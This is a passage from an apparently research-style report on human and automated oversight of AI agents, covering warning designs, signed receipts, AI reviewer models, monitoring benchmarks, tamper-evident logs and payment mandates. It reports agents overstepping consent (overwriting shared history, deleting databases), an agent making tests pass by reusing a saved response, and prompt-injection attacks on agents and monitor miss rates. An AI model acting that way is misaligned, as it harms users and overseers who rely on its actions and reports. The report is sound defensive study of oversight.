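| Retype the text | 68% | 40% | 73% |

With the ordinary dialog, people refused the fake publisher barely more often than the real one. Designs that kept people from proceeding immediately raised refusals of the fake publisher by 25 to 30 percentage points and refusals of the real one by much less, so people were better at telling the two apart. The result for swiping alone wasn't statistically significant.

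The yellow text worked well when people saw it once, but after many repetitions it was no better than the ordinary dialog. A coloured badge beside each of an agent's actions could lose its effect in the same way. The designs that required some action held up better. A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), found that more repetition weakened some of the designs, but not the two that made people interact with the text.

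The repetition took minutes rather than weeks, and the task was unrelated to security. People annoyed by the delays may also have been more eager to try "No". The results are therefore better evidence of how the designs rank than of how many overseers would notice a changed amount at work.

People can also notice the important line and still make a bad decision. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake publisher's name, 31 installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of those 31 picked the misspelled name from a list, so they had seen it and continued anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them. An overseer might similarly read a strange recipient's name and approve the payment, assuming that the software has checked it, and a "verified" badge would encourage that assumption.

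Making people wait helps only up to a point. In a third experiment, a game asked for either permission to store a cookie, which is harmless, or access to all the files on the computer. With the ordinary dialog, 57% of people granted the harmless request and 51% granted the dangerous one. With a moving highlight and a ten-second wait, those rates fell to 24% and 19%. The wait made people give up on both requests but did little to help them tell the two apart, though the groups with the longer wait had fewer than 40 people each.

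These designs also slow people down. The median person took 37 seconds to work out the swipe the first time, but under five seconds after practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the remaining delay at three to four seconds, which would add up to 13 minutes a day for someone with 200 prompts. That delay is too long for routine actions, but acceptable for the few that move money or delete things.

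Users often need to notice differences between what they asked for and what the agent is about to do. Before the agent bought the plane ticket, the prompt could show the requested "14th, refundable" beside the proposed "15th, non-refundable", and keep the "allow" button disabled until the user had clicked on each difference. Someone would have to turn the user's request into separate fields that the software could compare. Nobody seems to have tested exactly this design. The invoice experiment comes closest, since people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt included their original instructions and the relevant events.

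An easier option is to change how a warning looks. Vance and colleagues rotated between four variations: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling window and a window that zoomed in. An earlier study had used brain scans to test 12 variations, and these four held attention best. Varied warnings produced the gap of 21 percentage points in the three-week app experiment, and the students didn't have to do anything extra.

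But the students saw about five warnings a day, and an overseer who sees 200 prompts might get used to four variations within an hour. A new background also draws attention to the whole message rather than to the one detail that has changed. Constant variation might also make a fake prompt harder to recognise. It is probably best to vary only alerts that are already rare.

### Asking for something the prompt doesn't contain

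Many companies confirm a login by sending a prompt to the employee's phone. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger these prompts repeatedly, until the employee taps "approve" by mistake or to make them stop. Number matching defends against this by showing a short number on the login screen, which the employee has to type into the phone. An employee who isn't trying to log in has no number to type, so a careless tap no longer lets the attacker in.

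Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login prompts in its Authenticator app in 2023. Controlled evidence on how many wrong approvals it prevents is hard to find, so the argument for it is based mainly on how it works. Its effect should also last, because the software enforces it however tired the employee is. It adds a few seconds to each login. Its main weakness is that an attacker can phone the employee, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number to enter.

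Number matching requires a person to enter something from outside the prompt, whereas retyping a publisher's name only requires copying what is already on the screen. That difference would matter for agents. A user who wants to travel on the 14th might copy "15" from an approval prompt without noticing the error. If they had to enter the date before seeing the agent's choice, they would probably type "14", and the software would detect the mismatch even if they were paying little attention to the agent.

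This design is untested for agents. It suits a few important details that the user already knows, such as a date, a recipient or a maximum price. It wouldn't work for someone who asked the agent to find any good hotel, because they would have nothing to enter. It also wouldn't protect the user if the agent could read the prompt and fill in the answer itself.

### A short warning at the right moment

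*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the largest experiment on warnings at work. Over 15 months, a company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees in a wide range of jobs. The researchers counted dangerous actions, such as submitting a password or enabling the code in an attachment. They randomly assigned employees to see no warning above these emails, a short warning that the email looked suspicious, or a detailed one that gave reasons.

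| Warning | Dangerous actions | Approximate share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 893 | 2.3% |

Both warnings cut dangerous actions by at least two-thirds, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The detailed warning gave reasons, such as a mismatch between a link's text and its real destination. Facts seemed more useful in the invoice experiment, perhaps because those prompts gave no verdict and people needed the facts to reach one. In the company's emails, the warning already told people to be careful.

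These passive warnings sat above the email without interrupting anyone. They probably worked better than the padlock because they signaled danger and appeared where people had to decide.

But the conditions were close to ideal. The company put the warnings only on its own fake emails, so they were never false alarms, and each employee received at most eight in 15 months. Lain and colleagues point out that some people may have learned to associate the warnings with company exercises. A real email filter would also flag harmless messages, and people might then trust the warnings less.

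Training had the opposite effect. The company sent half the employees to a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. The page explained the clues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, both optional. This group took 2,730 dangerous actions over the 15 months, compared with 2,155 in the group that never saw the page.

A questionnaire suggests a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. The experiment tested only voluntary training, and a compulsory course might have worked better.

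For overseeing agents, this favours showing a short message next to the decision, such as "this supplier's bank details changed yesterday", over teaching people to read receipts. The fact in the message could come from a receipt, which the overseer would need to open only if they doubted the message or wanted to dispute something later.

### A sign backed by hardware

One experiment found that people could use a sign based on cryptographic evidence. In *SafeKeeper*, Krawiecka, Kurnikov and colleagues (2017) built a system to protect passwords from dishonest or hacked websites. A small program handles each password inside a sealed part of the server's processor, where even the website's owner can't read it. The processor produces a signed statement that identifies the program (hardware attestation), and an add-on in the user's browser checks the statement. The check took under a second on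 average.

If the check succeeds, the add-on displays an icon in the browser. When the user clicks it, the page dims and the protected boxes turn green. A dishonest site can colour its own password box green, but it can't control the icon or tell when the user has clicked it. To tell which boxes are protected, a user therefore has to click the icon and see which ones turn green.

The researchers gave 64 people the instructions that come with the add-on, then asked them to judge 25 copies of popular websites. Nine of the sites protected the password. Of the other 16, ten had a fake green highlight on the password box, and four of those ten also triggered the genuine icon because they protected some other box. These participants judged 86.8% of the sites correctly, compared with 74% for another 22 people who received no instructions.

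The researchers compared these scores with random guessing, which would give 50%, but answering "no" every time would have scored 64%. Checking only whether the icon was there, without clicking on it, would have scored 84%, because the icon was misleading on just four sites. The 86.8% score is therefore good evidence that people could find the icon, but weak evidence that they could spot the subtler fakes. The overall score also doesn't separate missed fakes from needless suspicion.

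Instruction accounts for the difference of about 13 percentage points between the two groups. The narrow task probably matters more. Participants had to answer whether each website protected the password using SafeKeeper, so they knew what to look for. They had no purchase to finish and entered no passwords. The bank customers who ignored a missing padlock had a different task and no reminder to look for it. Nearly 58% of the SafeKeeper participants said they didn't usually check for a secure connection when browsing.

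Two months later, the researchers invited back the 20 people with the highest scores. Without seeing the instructions again, they got 91% right, compared with 93% the first time. This shows that people who learn the sign well can remember it, but it is weak evidence about the other 44 participants. The second test also used the same websites, in a different order.

SafeKeeper's sign also showed users exactly what they needed to know, which an agent's badge often couldn't do. If the password box was protected, typing the password was safe even on a fake site, so users didn't have to judge whether the site was honest. No such sign can show whether an agent has chosen the right plane ticket. The closest equivalent would be a badge for a narrower question, such as whether the agent's operator can read a card number the user is about to enter. With a short lesson and a fixed place on the screen,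 that badge might work about as well as SafeKeeper's, but nobody has tested one on people using agents.

The participants never saw the hardware evidence, and they would presumably have scored the same with an identical icon that no evidence supported. The attestation makes the icon hard to forge, while the instructions and the task get people to use it, and a badge for agents would need both.

### Planted test cases

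Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and then show screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners more targets to find and feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also lets supervisors measure hit rates. But a high hit rate on inserted weapons doesn't prove that inserting them has made anyone better at finding real ones.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that practice can partly remedy people's tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and his colleagues, who had shown this tendency, later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets in the stretches that followed, when they received no feedback. Adding only a few extra targets may help less, since targets would still be rare.

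The fake phishing emails were planted cases too, and employees could report them with a button in their email program. Employees reported about 9% of the fake emails, and that rate held steady for 15 months. Because everyone received them, the experiment can't show whether planting them made people more alert.

Employees who were told that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more than those who got no such feedback, but the comparison is flawed. The group without feedback included people who would have received it for a correct report but had reported only harmless emails. People who reported one harmless email and then stopped would make that group look less active.

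An agent's operator could plant bad requests among real approval prompts and make sure none of them could run. Anthropic's dangerous command was such a test, but each tester saw only one, so it measured alertness and wasn't designed to improve it. About 100 planted requests are needed to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that people catch. A team of 20 could review five each, which would take about 33 minutes of their combined time at 20 seconds per request.

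Such tests would also be the most direct way to find out whether receipts help. The operator could show receipts beside a random half of the planted requests and compare the hit rates. It would have to count refusals of real, harmless requests too, because overseers who expect a test may refuse more requests overall.

The phishing experiment also suggests a risk. If an overseer approves a planted request and is then told that the software blocked it, they may conclude that the software will block real ones too.

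## What changes when software checks the receipts?

An overseer who assumes that software will block a bad request is sometimes right. In several successful security measures, software checks a cryptographic proof every time, acts on the result, and shows people nothing unless the check fails. Three of these measures are similar enough to receipts to suggest what automatic checking could do for agents.

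### Certificate Transparency

A browser accepts a website's certificate if it comes from a certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust to issue them. In 2011 an intruder at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, created false certificates for Google and others. Someone used one to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, mostly in Iran, whose browsers treated the connections as secure. DigiNotar's certificates weren't publicly listed, so Google couldn't look for false ones.

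Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after this attack, creates such a list:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public transparency logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, usually within a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
4. The browser checks for timestamps from enough logs that it recognises, and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
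5. Programs called monitors read every new log entry, and alert a site's owner when a certificate appears for its address.

Chrome has required signed timestamps for all new certificates since 2018. In 2015, when it required them only for extended validation certificates, Google found in the logs that a company owned by Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more in the logs within minutes, and the eventual count was over 2,600. After further problems, browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether, which protected people who had never heard of signed timestamps.

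The logs help only if someone acts on them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025. The company said its monitoring didn't cover that kind of certificate, and it received too many alerts about its other addresses to review them by hand.

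### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys that a phone or computer creates for one website. A security key is a small separate device that does the same job. At login, the site sends a random number. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs both with the private key for that address. If the user is on a convincing copy of their bank's site, the device has no key for the copy's address, so it signs nothing, whether or not the user inspects the address.

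The evidence for this is the strongest of the three. In early 2017, Google began requiring its more than 85,000 employees to use security keys. In mid-2018, it said it had had no confirmed account takeovers since. In a 2019 study of Google users' accounts, text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks and phone prompts stopped 90%, while nobody who relied only on security keys fell victim.

In 2022, attackers sent Cloudflare employees text messages with a link to a fake login page. Three employees typed in their passwords, which is the mistake that padlocks and bank pictures were supposed to prevent. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare also required a security key.

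### Automatic key verification

Messaging apps used to rely on users to compare encryption keys by hand, and few did. WhatsApp announced an automatic check in 2023, and Apple added one to iMessage later that year. Each company keeps a directory of its users' public keys and publishes a top hash that depends on the whole directory. When a phone fetches a friend's key, it also gets a short proof that the key is in the directory. The friend's own phone can check that the friend's entry is correct, so it could find a false key unless the company kept two versions of the directory. An auditor could detect that by comparing top hashes.

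The software check takes moments, while the pairs in Vaziripour's study who knew what to do needed about eleven minutes. But neither Apple nor WhatsApp seems to have published how many false keys it has caught, so the evidence so far is about ease and scale. The check isn't fully automatic, since Apple's users have to turn it on and WhatsApp's have to open a contact's encryption screen.

### Applying this to agents

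A receipt exists only after an action, but software can require valid receipts for earlier steps before it allows the next one. For example, a bank could refuse an agent's payment unless it came with the user's signed spending limit and the supplier's signed invoice, and the amounts and account numbers agreed. The bank wouldn't ask a person to approve the payment, so a tired overseer couldn't approve it by reflex.

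Figuera proposes that software also match the agent's own trace of its work against receipts from the services it called, and treat any call that appears in only one of them as a warning. For now, this comparison makes sense only for services known to issue receipts. To expose missing receipts, Figuera suggests that certain services send one at regular intervals even if the agent hasn't called them, so that a gap would stand out, but nobody has built this.

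The designer then has to choose what happens after a mismatch. Basu describes a strict setting, meant for uses such as trading, and a standard one. The strict setting blocks any answer with an unresolved contradiction, while the standard one delivers the answer with a warning. The strict setting seems safer when money is involved, because people often miss or dismiss warnings.

### 109 alerts a day

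Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong actions and wrongly flags 1% of the right ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

An overseer who spends 20 seconds on each item could review these 109 alerts in 36 minutes, compared with about 56 hours for all 10,000 actions. But only 8% of the alerts are real, and the overseer may learn to dismiss them, as people did with certificate warnings.

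| Checker | Wrong actions caught | Right actions flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 (8%) |
| Catches every wrong action | 100% | 1% | 110 | 10 (9%) |
| Flags fewer right actions | 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| Exact mismatch test | 30% | 0.01% | 4 | 3 (75%) |

When wrong actions are this rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines whether an alert is worth reading. An exact comparison, such as checking whether the amount in the agent's report equals the amount on the receipt, can keep that rate very low because it requires no judgement. False alarms come only from faults such as a time-zone error.

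Software checks work best when they compare one field with another. Basu's checker instead compared receipts with ordinary sentences, and it flagged 4% of error-free answers. If it flagged actions at the same rate, 10,000 error-free actions a day would produce about 400 false alerts. It caught the fewest errors in Chinese, partly because it sometimes misread large numbers, which Chinese groups in units of ten thousand.

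The weakness of the exact test is that it catches only 30% of the wrong actions in the table. That figure is invented, but the true one could also be low, because many wrong actions produce no mismatch. The purchase of the wrong plane ticket, for example, produced none because all the records agreed.

The same action can also be right for one user and wrong for another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) evaluates AI safety filters on this distinction, using four versions of each scenario that differ in what the user has authorised. An exact test can tell these cases apart only if the user has recorded the relevant limits beforehand. Otherwise, someone or something has to judge what the user wanted.

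### AI models as reviewers

Companies increasingly give that job to another AI model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without review, while a separate model reviews riskier actions such as running commands. This model first does a quick check that favours blocking, then reviews anything it flagged more carefully. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The user is prompted only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

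The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and removes the tools' outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. Without those outputs, the reviewer can't see the results that receipts would record.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where they needed no approval. The reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The example doesn't show how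 many of the 10,000 actions were wrong, or whether the three that reached the user were among them.

Published error rates vary widely with the test. The independent test in the table is from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
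| Auto mode | Real overreach and ordinary work at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | The planted command that testers saw | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests by Ji and colleagues | 81% | 20% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented overreach, and real requests that users had approved | 10% | 1% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An exact mismatch test can't judge consent, so both kinds of checker share this weakness.

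Ji and colleagues tested this weak point with requests in which permitted and forbidden targets were close together, so their 81% is a poor estimate for everyday work, just as Anthropic's 17% is a poor estimate for ambiguous instructions. They also tested an early version of auto mode and counted harmful actions that it never sends to its reviewing model.

The planted commands give the most direct comparison with people. Auto mode caught 89% of them, while the testers caught 13.6%. Testers caught only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. However, the commands were clearly dangerous rather than ambiguous.

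Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users often chose the mode themselves, and another model graded the harm, so the reviewer may not account for the entire difference.

In another test, Apollo Research wrote synthetic attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses. Anthropic's improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% and also helped against attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in what they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with no permission checks at all, so most of the resistance came from the models. Anthropic commissioned that test. The programmer Simon Willison,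 who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 (Willison, 2026), wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the result.

### Reviewers that see what an action does

A reviewer can judge an action much better with evidence of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for deleting temporary files and rebuilding a program. The same command may be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another.

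The Caper system saves a copy of a sealed environment's current state, then runs the agent's command there. It records which files changed, whether the command read passwords or other protected data, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A reviewing model gets a short report of these effects. If the model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

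The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Model that saw the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
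| The same model, also shown the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the model prevented harm mostly by flagging actions indiscriminately. Predicting the effects prevented more harm but didn't reduce false alarms. Seeing the real effects almost eliminated false alarms. The auto mode result comes from Anthropic's software with another company's model as the reviewer, so it isn't the error rate of the product customers use. On a second benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied kinds of harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

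Caper's report is in effect an unsigned receipt for an action that software can still undo. The median review took 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it. But this approach doesn't work for sending an email or paying a supplier, because software can't try out those actions and then undo them. A travel site could offer something similar by holding a seat and returning the exact date and fare before it takes payment.

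### Choices that the user never saw

An agent may also make mistakes that involve no dangerous command, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis or changing how it scores a result, and the user may never find out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find such choices in programming work.

One part uses 100 real sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user most needs to confirm and point to the evidence for it. As monitors, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three models examined more closely, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

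The other two parts use complete programs. In one, the researchers deleted rules from the task description, and the monitor had to detect that the program followed rules the user had never stated. In the other, they changed the program's behaviour in ways its existing tests didn't catch.

Ordinary software, without another AI model, organised the evidence by grouping each request with the agent's actions and responses and linking related tasks. With this version of the record, the share of real sessions with a correct piece of evidence rose to between 37% and 61%. Receipts could supply entries for such a record, but monitors would still have to work out what mattered.

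False alarms were a larger problem. The researchers gave three models cases with and without a decision worth raising. Across all the tests, the models flagged 46–94% of the cases with one and 12–88% of those without. On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% and 88% respectively, so an alert from it was almost no evidence of such a decision. GLM-5.3 did best on those sessions when given the organised record, flagging 54% and 16%. If one session in ten contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts per 100 sessions, about five of them correct.

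In five further cases, the researchers ran Codex once with a review procedure based on this method and once without it. These cases are illustrations rather than a measurement, but two of them show where receipts would and wouldn't help. In one, tests of a connection to an outside service passed because the agent had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. If that service normally issued receipts, a missing one would have exposed this. In another, the user hadn't said whether accuracy or catching every relevant case mattered more, and the agent decided on its own to favor accuracy. Receipts would have recorded the work correctly without revealing that there was a choice to make.

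### Who writes the rules?

Automatic checking means trusting whoever writes the rules and runs the checker, rather than the overseer. In auto mode, Anthropic makes both the agent and the reviewing model, writes the fixed part of the instructions, and publishes most of the results. Users and administrators can choose which services to trust, what to block and what exceptions to allow, but many will probably keep the defaults.

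Certificate Transparency also gave a few companies a lot of power, because browser makers decide which logs count. It limits that power by requiring timestamps from more than one log and by letting anyone run a monitor. Agents could have a similar arrangement. Wu and colleagues replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code with their own, which shows that an outside checker is technically possible. Signed receipts would make this easier, because a checker run by the user or the user's bank could confirm a supplier's signature without trusting the agent's operator. Outside checkers can have bad rules too, but the user could at least choose between them.

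### Will people lose practice?

If software handles nearly everything, overseers may be less able to judge the few cases that reach them. This hardly matters for signatures, which people could never check by eye, but it matters more for judging actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which assumes that they remain able to.

The evidence that overseers lose skill is still indirect, and answering hundreds of prompts doesn't seem to give them good training either. Fewer prompts also don't guarantee better judgement. In Yan's experiment, people didn't block more overreach when a model had screened the actions first. Occasional planted requests might preserve the skill better than constant approvals, though this is untested for agents.

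### Why would an airline issue receipts?

Services have little reason to issue receipts today, but Figuera suggests three possible incentives. A law could require receipts. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which organisations using those systems must keep for six months, but it doesn't require receipts from the services that agents call. Payment companies could refuse to settle an agent's purchase without a receipt. Or customers could pay more for services that issue receipts, but this seems the least likely because few people would know what they were paying for.

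Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to publish their certificates. They did it because Chrome would otherwise reject them, and few websites were willing to lose Chrome's users. Google introduced the rule gradually, starting with extended validation certificates in 2015. A card network could similarly start with large payments made by agents. An AI company has less leverage, because an agent that refused to deal with most airlines would be of little use for booking travel.

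Software could already compare an agent's report with some existing records, without a new receipt format. Banks notify customers of card payments, and airlines email a confirmation after each booking. The sending mail system usually signs that email so that the receiving system can check where it came from.

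## Do receipts change oversight through audits and accountability?

An airline's confirmation email settles most arguments about a booking because neither side has much reason to doubt it. Stronger records matter when the record keeper may be at fault. For example, if an agent deletes a company's live database, the agent's operator might not want anyone to find out whether a person approved the command. Overseers may also be more careful if they expect an auditor, investigator or court to examine the evidence.

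### What an investigator can establish

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a logging system for AI agents. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved it, what ran, and what changed. It also records the documents the agent used, its code version, and any other agent that requested the action.

Each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry. The software gives each batch of 100 entries a single hash and publishes that hash on a blockchain, a public database that many independent computers maintain. The researchers then tested each kind of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 invented actions. The table shows how often a checker detected the tampering.

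| Tampering | Ordinary log | Linked entries | Linked entries in sealed batches | Batch hashes also published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Producing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figures reflect one miss in ten, which occurred at the log's last entry, where such chains are usually weakest. The checker could expose a second version of the log only by comparing it with the published hashes.

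These results mostly confirm that the software behaves as the mathematics implies. They also depend on the evidence for the check surviving somewhere the intruder can't reach. Like other receipts, the entries can't reveal actions that bypass the recorder, and an intruder who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on. Publishing hashes is cheap, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost blockchain. But a published hash proves only that a log existed, so someone also has to keep the log and be willing to hand it over.

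The system also made evidence easier to find. When the researchers planted a failure and looked for the safety check that had evaluated it, a text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. The structured records did equally well without hashes, so this benefit didn't come from cryptography. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their system with a very basic log, so the gain over a good commercial logging product would probably be smaller.

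Cryptography matters when the parties don't trust each other. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, every version of the log contained the answer, but only the published hashes let an outsider confirm it without trusting either side's records. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler if the two sides agree on one beforehand.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own signed log to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may be honest and careful, but investigators still depend on their word. Investigators have better reason to trust a flight recorder, because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a signed statement from the computer's hardware, much as SafeKeeper does, to confirm which software wrote the log.

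Investigators may also want to know why an agent acted, but there is some disagreement about whether to log its reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and AI companies' contracts may forbid logging it. Reasoning could reveal that the agent that bought the wrong plane ticket had misread the date. But it is the agent's own account, so it may be inaccurate even if it is signed.

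### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. They usually wouldn't apply to an agent that books flights.

The duties are already in the Act, but they don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. An updated copy of *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date for Annex III.

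The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major changes, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

Some companies sell cryptographic logs as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* lists hash chains and signatures among the product features that address the law. But neither Article 12 nor TensorTrail's own summary of the legal duty mentions hashes, signatures or tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who might benefit from a stricter reading, also write that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, describes how to meet the requirements with ordinary logs and version tracking. Article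 12 doesn't require a signed log, though one may be a good choice for an operator that expects a dispute.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the article doesn't require a record showing that they resisted it.

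The Act comes closest to requiring such a record for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people, but not to show what they looked at or how long they took. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are inadequate because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't capture.

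### Signed payment mandates

Signed records have come closest to everyday use in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. A user who is present approves the final basket, while a user who is absent signs limits in advance. If the user who wanted a refundable ticket for the 14th chose the second mode, the purchase would go roughly like this:

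1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts the limits.
2. Separate software, which must not rely on a language model, shows the user the limits and obtains a signature.
3. The agent finds a ticket, and the airline signs a description of the ticket and its price.
4. The agent signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a hash of the airline's description.
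5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The airline's software checks the ticket against the user's limits, then either completes the sale or refuses it. Either way, it returns a receipt.

In a dispute, an investigator would recompute the hash of the airline's description, confirm that both mandates refer to it, and match each receipt to its mandate. They would also check the ticket against the user's signed limits.

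Limits that included "refundable" and "the 14th" would let the airline's software reject the wrong ticket before anyone paid. But the agent drafts the limits, so if it misread the date, the user would see "the 15th" in the limits they were about to sign. A user who signed without reading them would create strong evidence against themselves.

Mandates that pass these checks can, according to the specification, serve as evidence of what the user saw, but they are better evidence of what the user signed. AP2 also lets verifiers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, in which case the proof of consent depends partly on the agent's provider.

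AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable, but the specification does not cover the liability decision itself or how long anyone must keep the evidence.

*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, in March as a joint project with Google. Verifiable Intent links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one record, and shows each party only the details it needs. Mastercard published the specification and some sample code that day, but planned to connect Verifiable Intent to its Agent Pay product over the following months. Mastercard also reported live purchases by agents in Latin America and the Caribbean, but said it was still adding Verifiable Intent to its payments.

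Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 for a narrower purpose, to help merchants tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots. In July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases from independent merchants in Europe, within limits that cardholders had set.

Agents can already buy things with real cards, but it is much less clear whether signed mandates have settled any disputes. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents on 17 September, with optional limits on spending and retailers, while Visa was still deploying its main product for agents. Mastercard said Verifiable Intent could help resolve disputes, but when asked who would be responsible for a purchase outside the user's instructions, it pointed to the record and didn't name anyone.

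Few people may want the second mode yet. In a survey that Sataua cites, only 7% of fashion shoppers in the US and UK would let an AI assistant buy things without their approval, even under conditions set in advance. If most people insist on approving each purchase, the quality of the evidence will depend on how carefully they read the approval prompts.

### Does the prospect of review make people more careful?

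People might read more carefully if they expected to explain their decisions later. The best-known test of this used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* shows how large the problem was without accountability. Eighty students had to keep a plane on target while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

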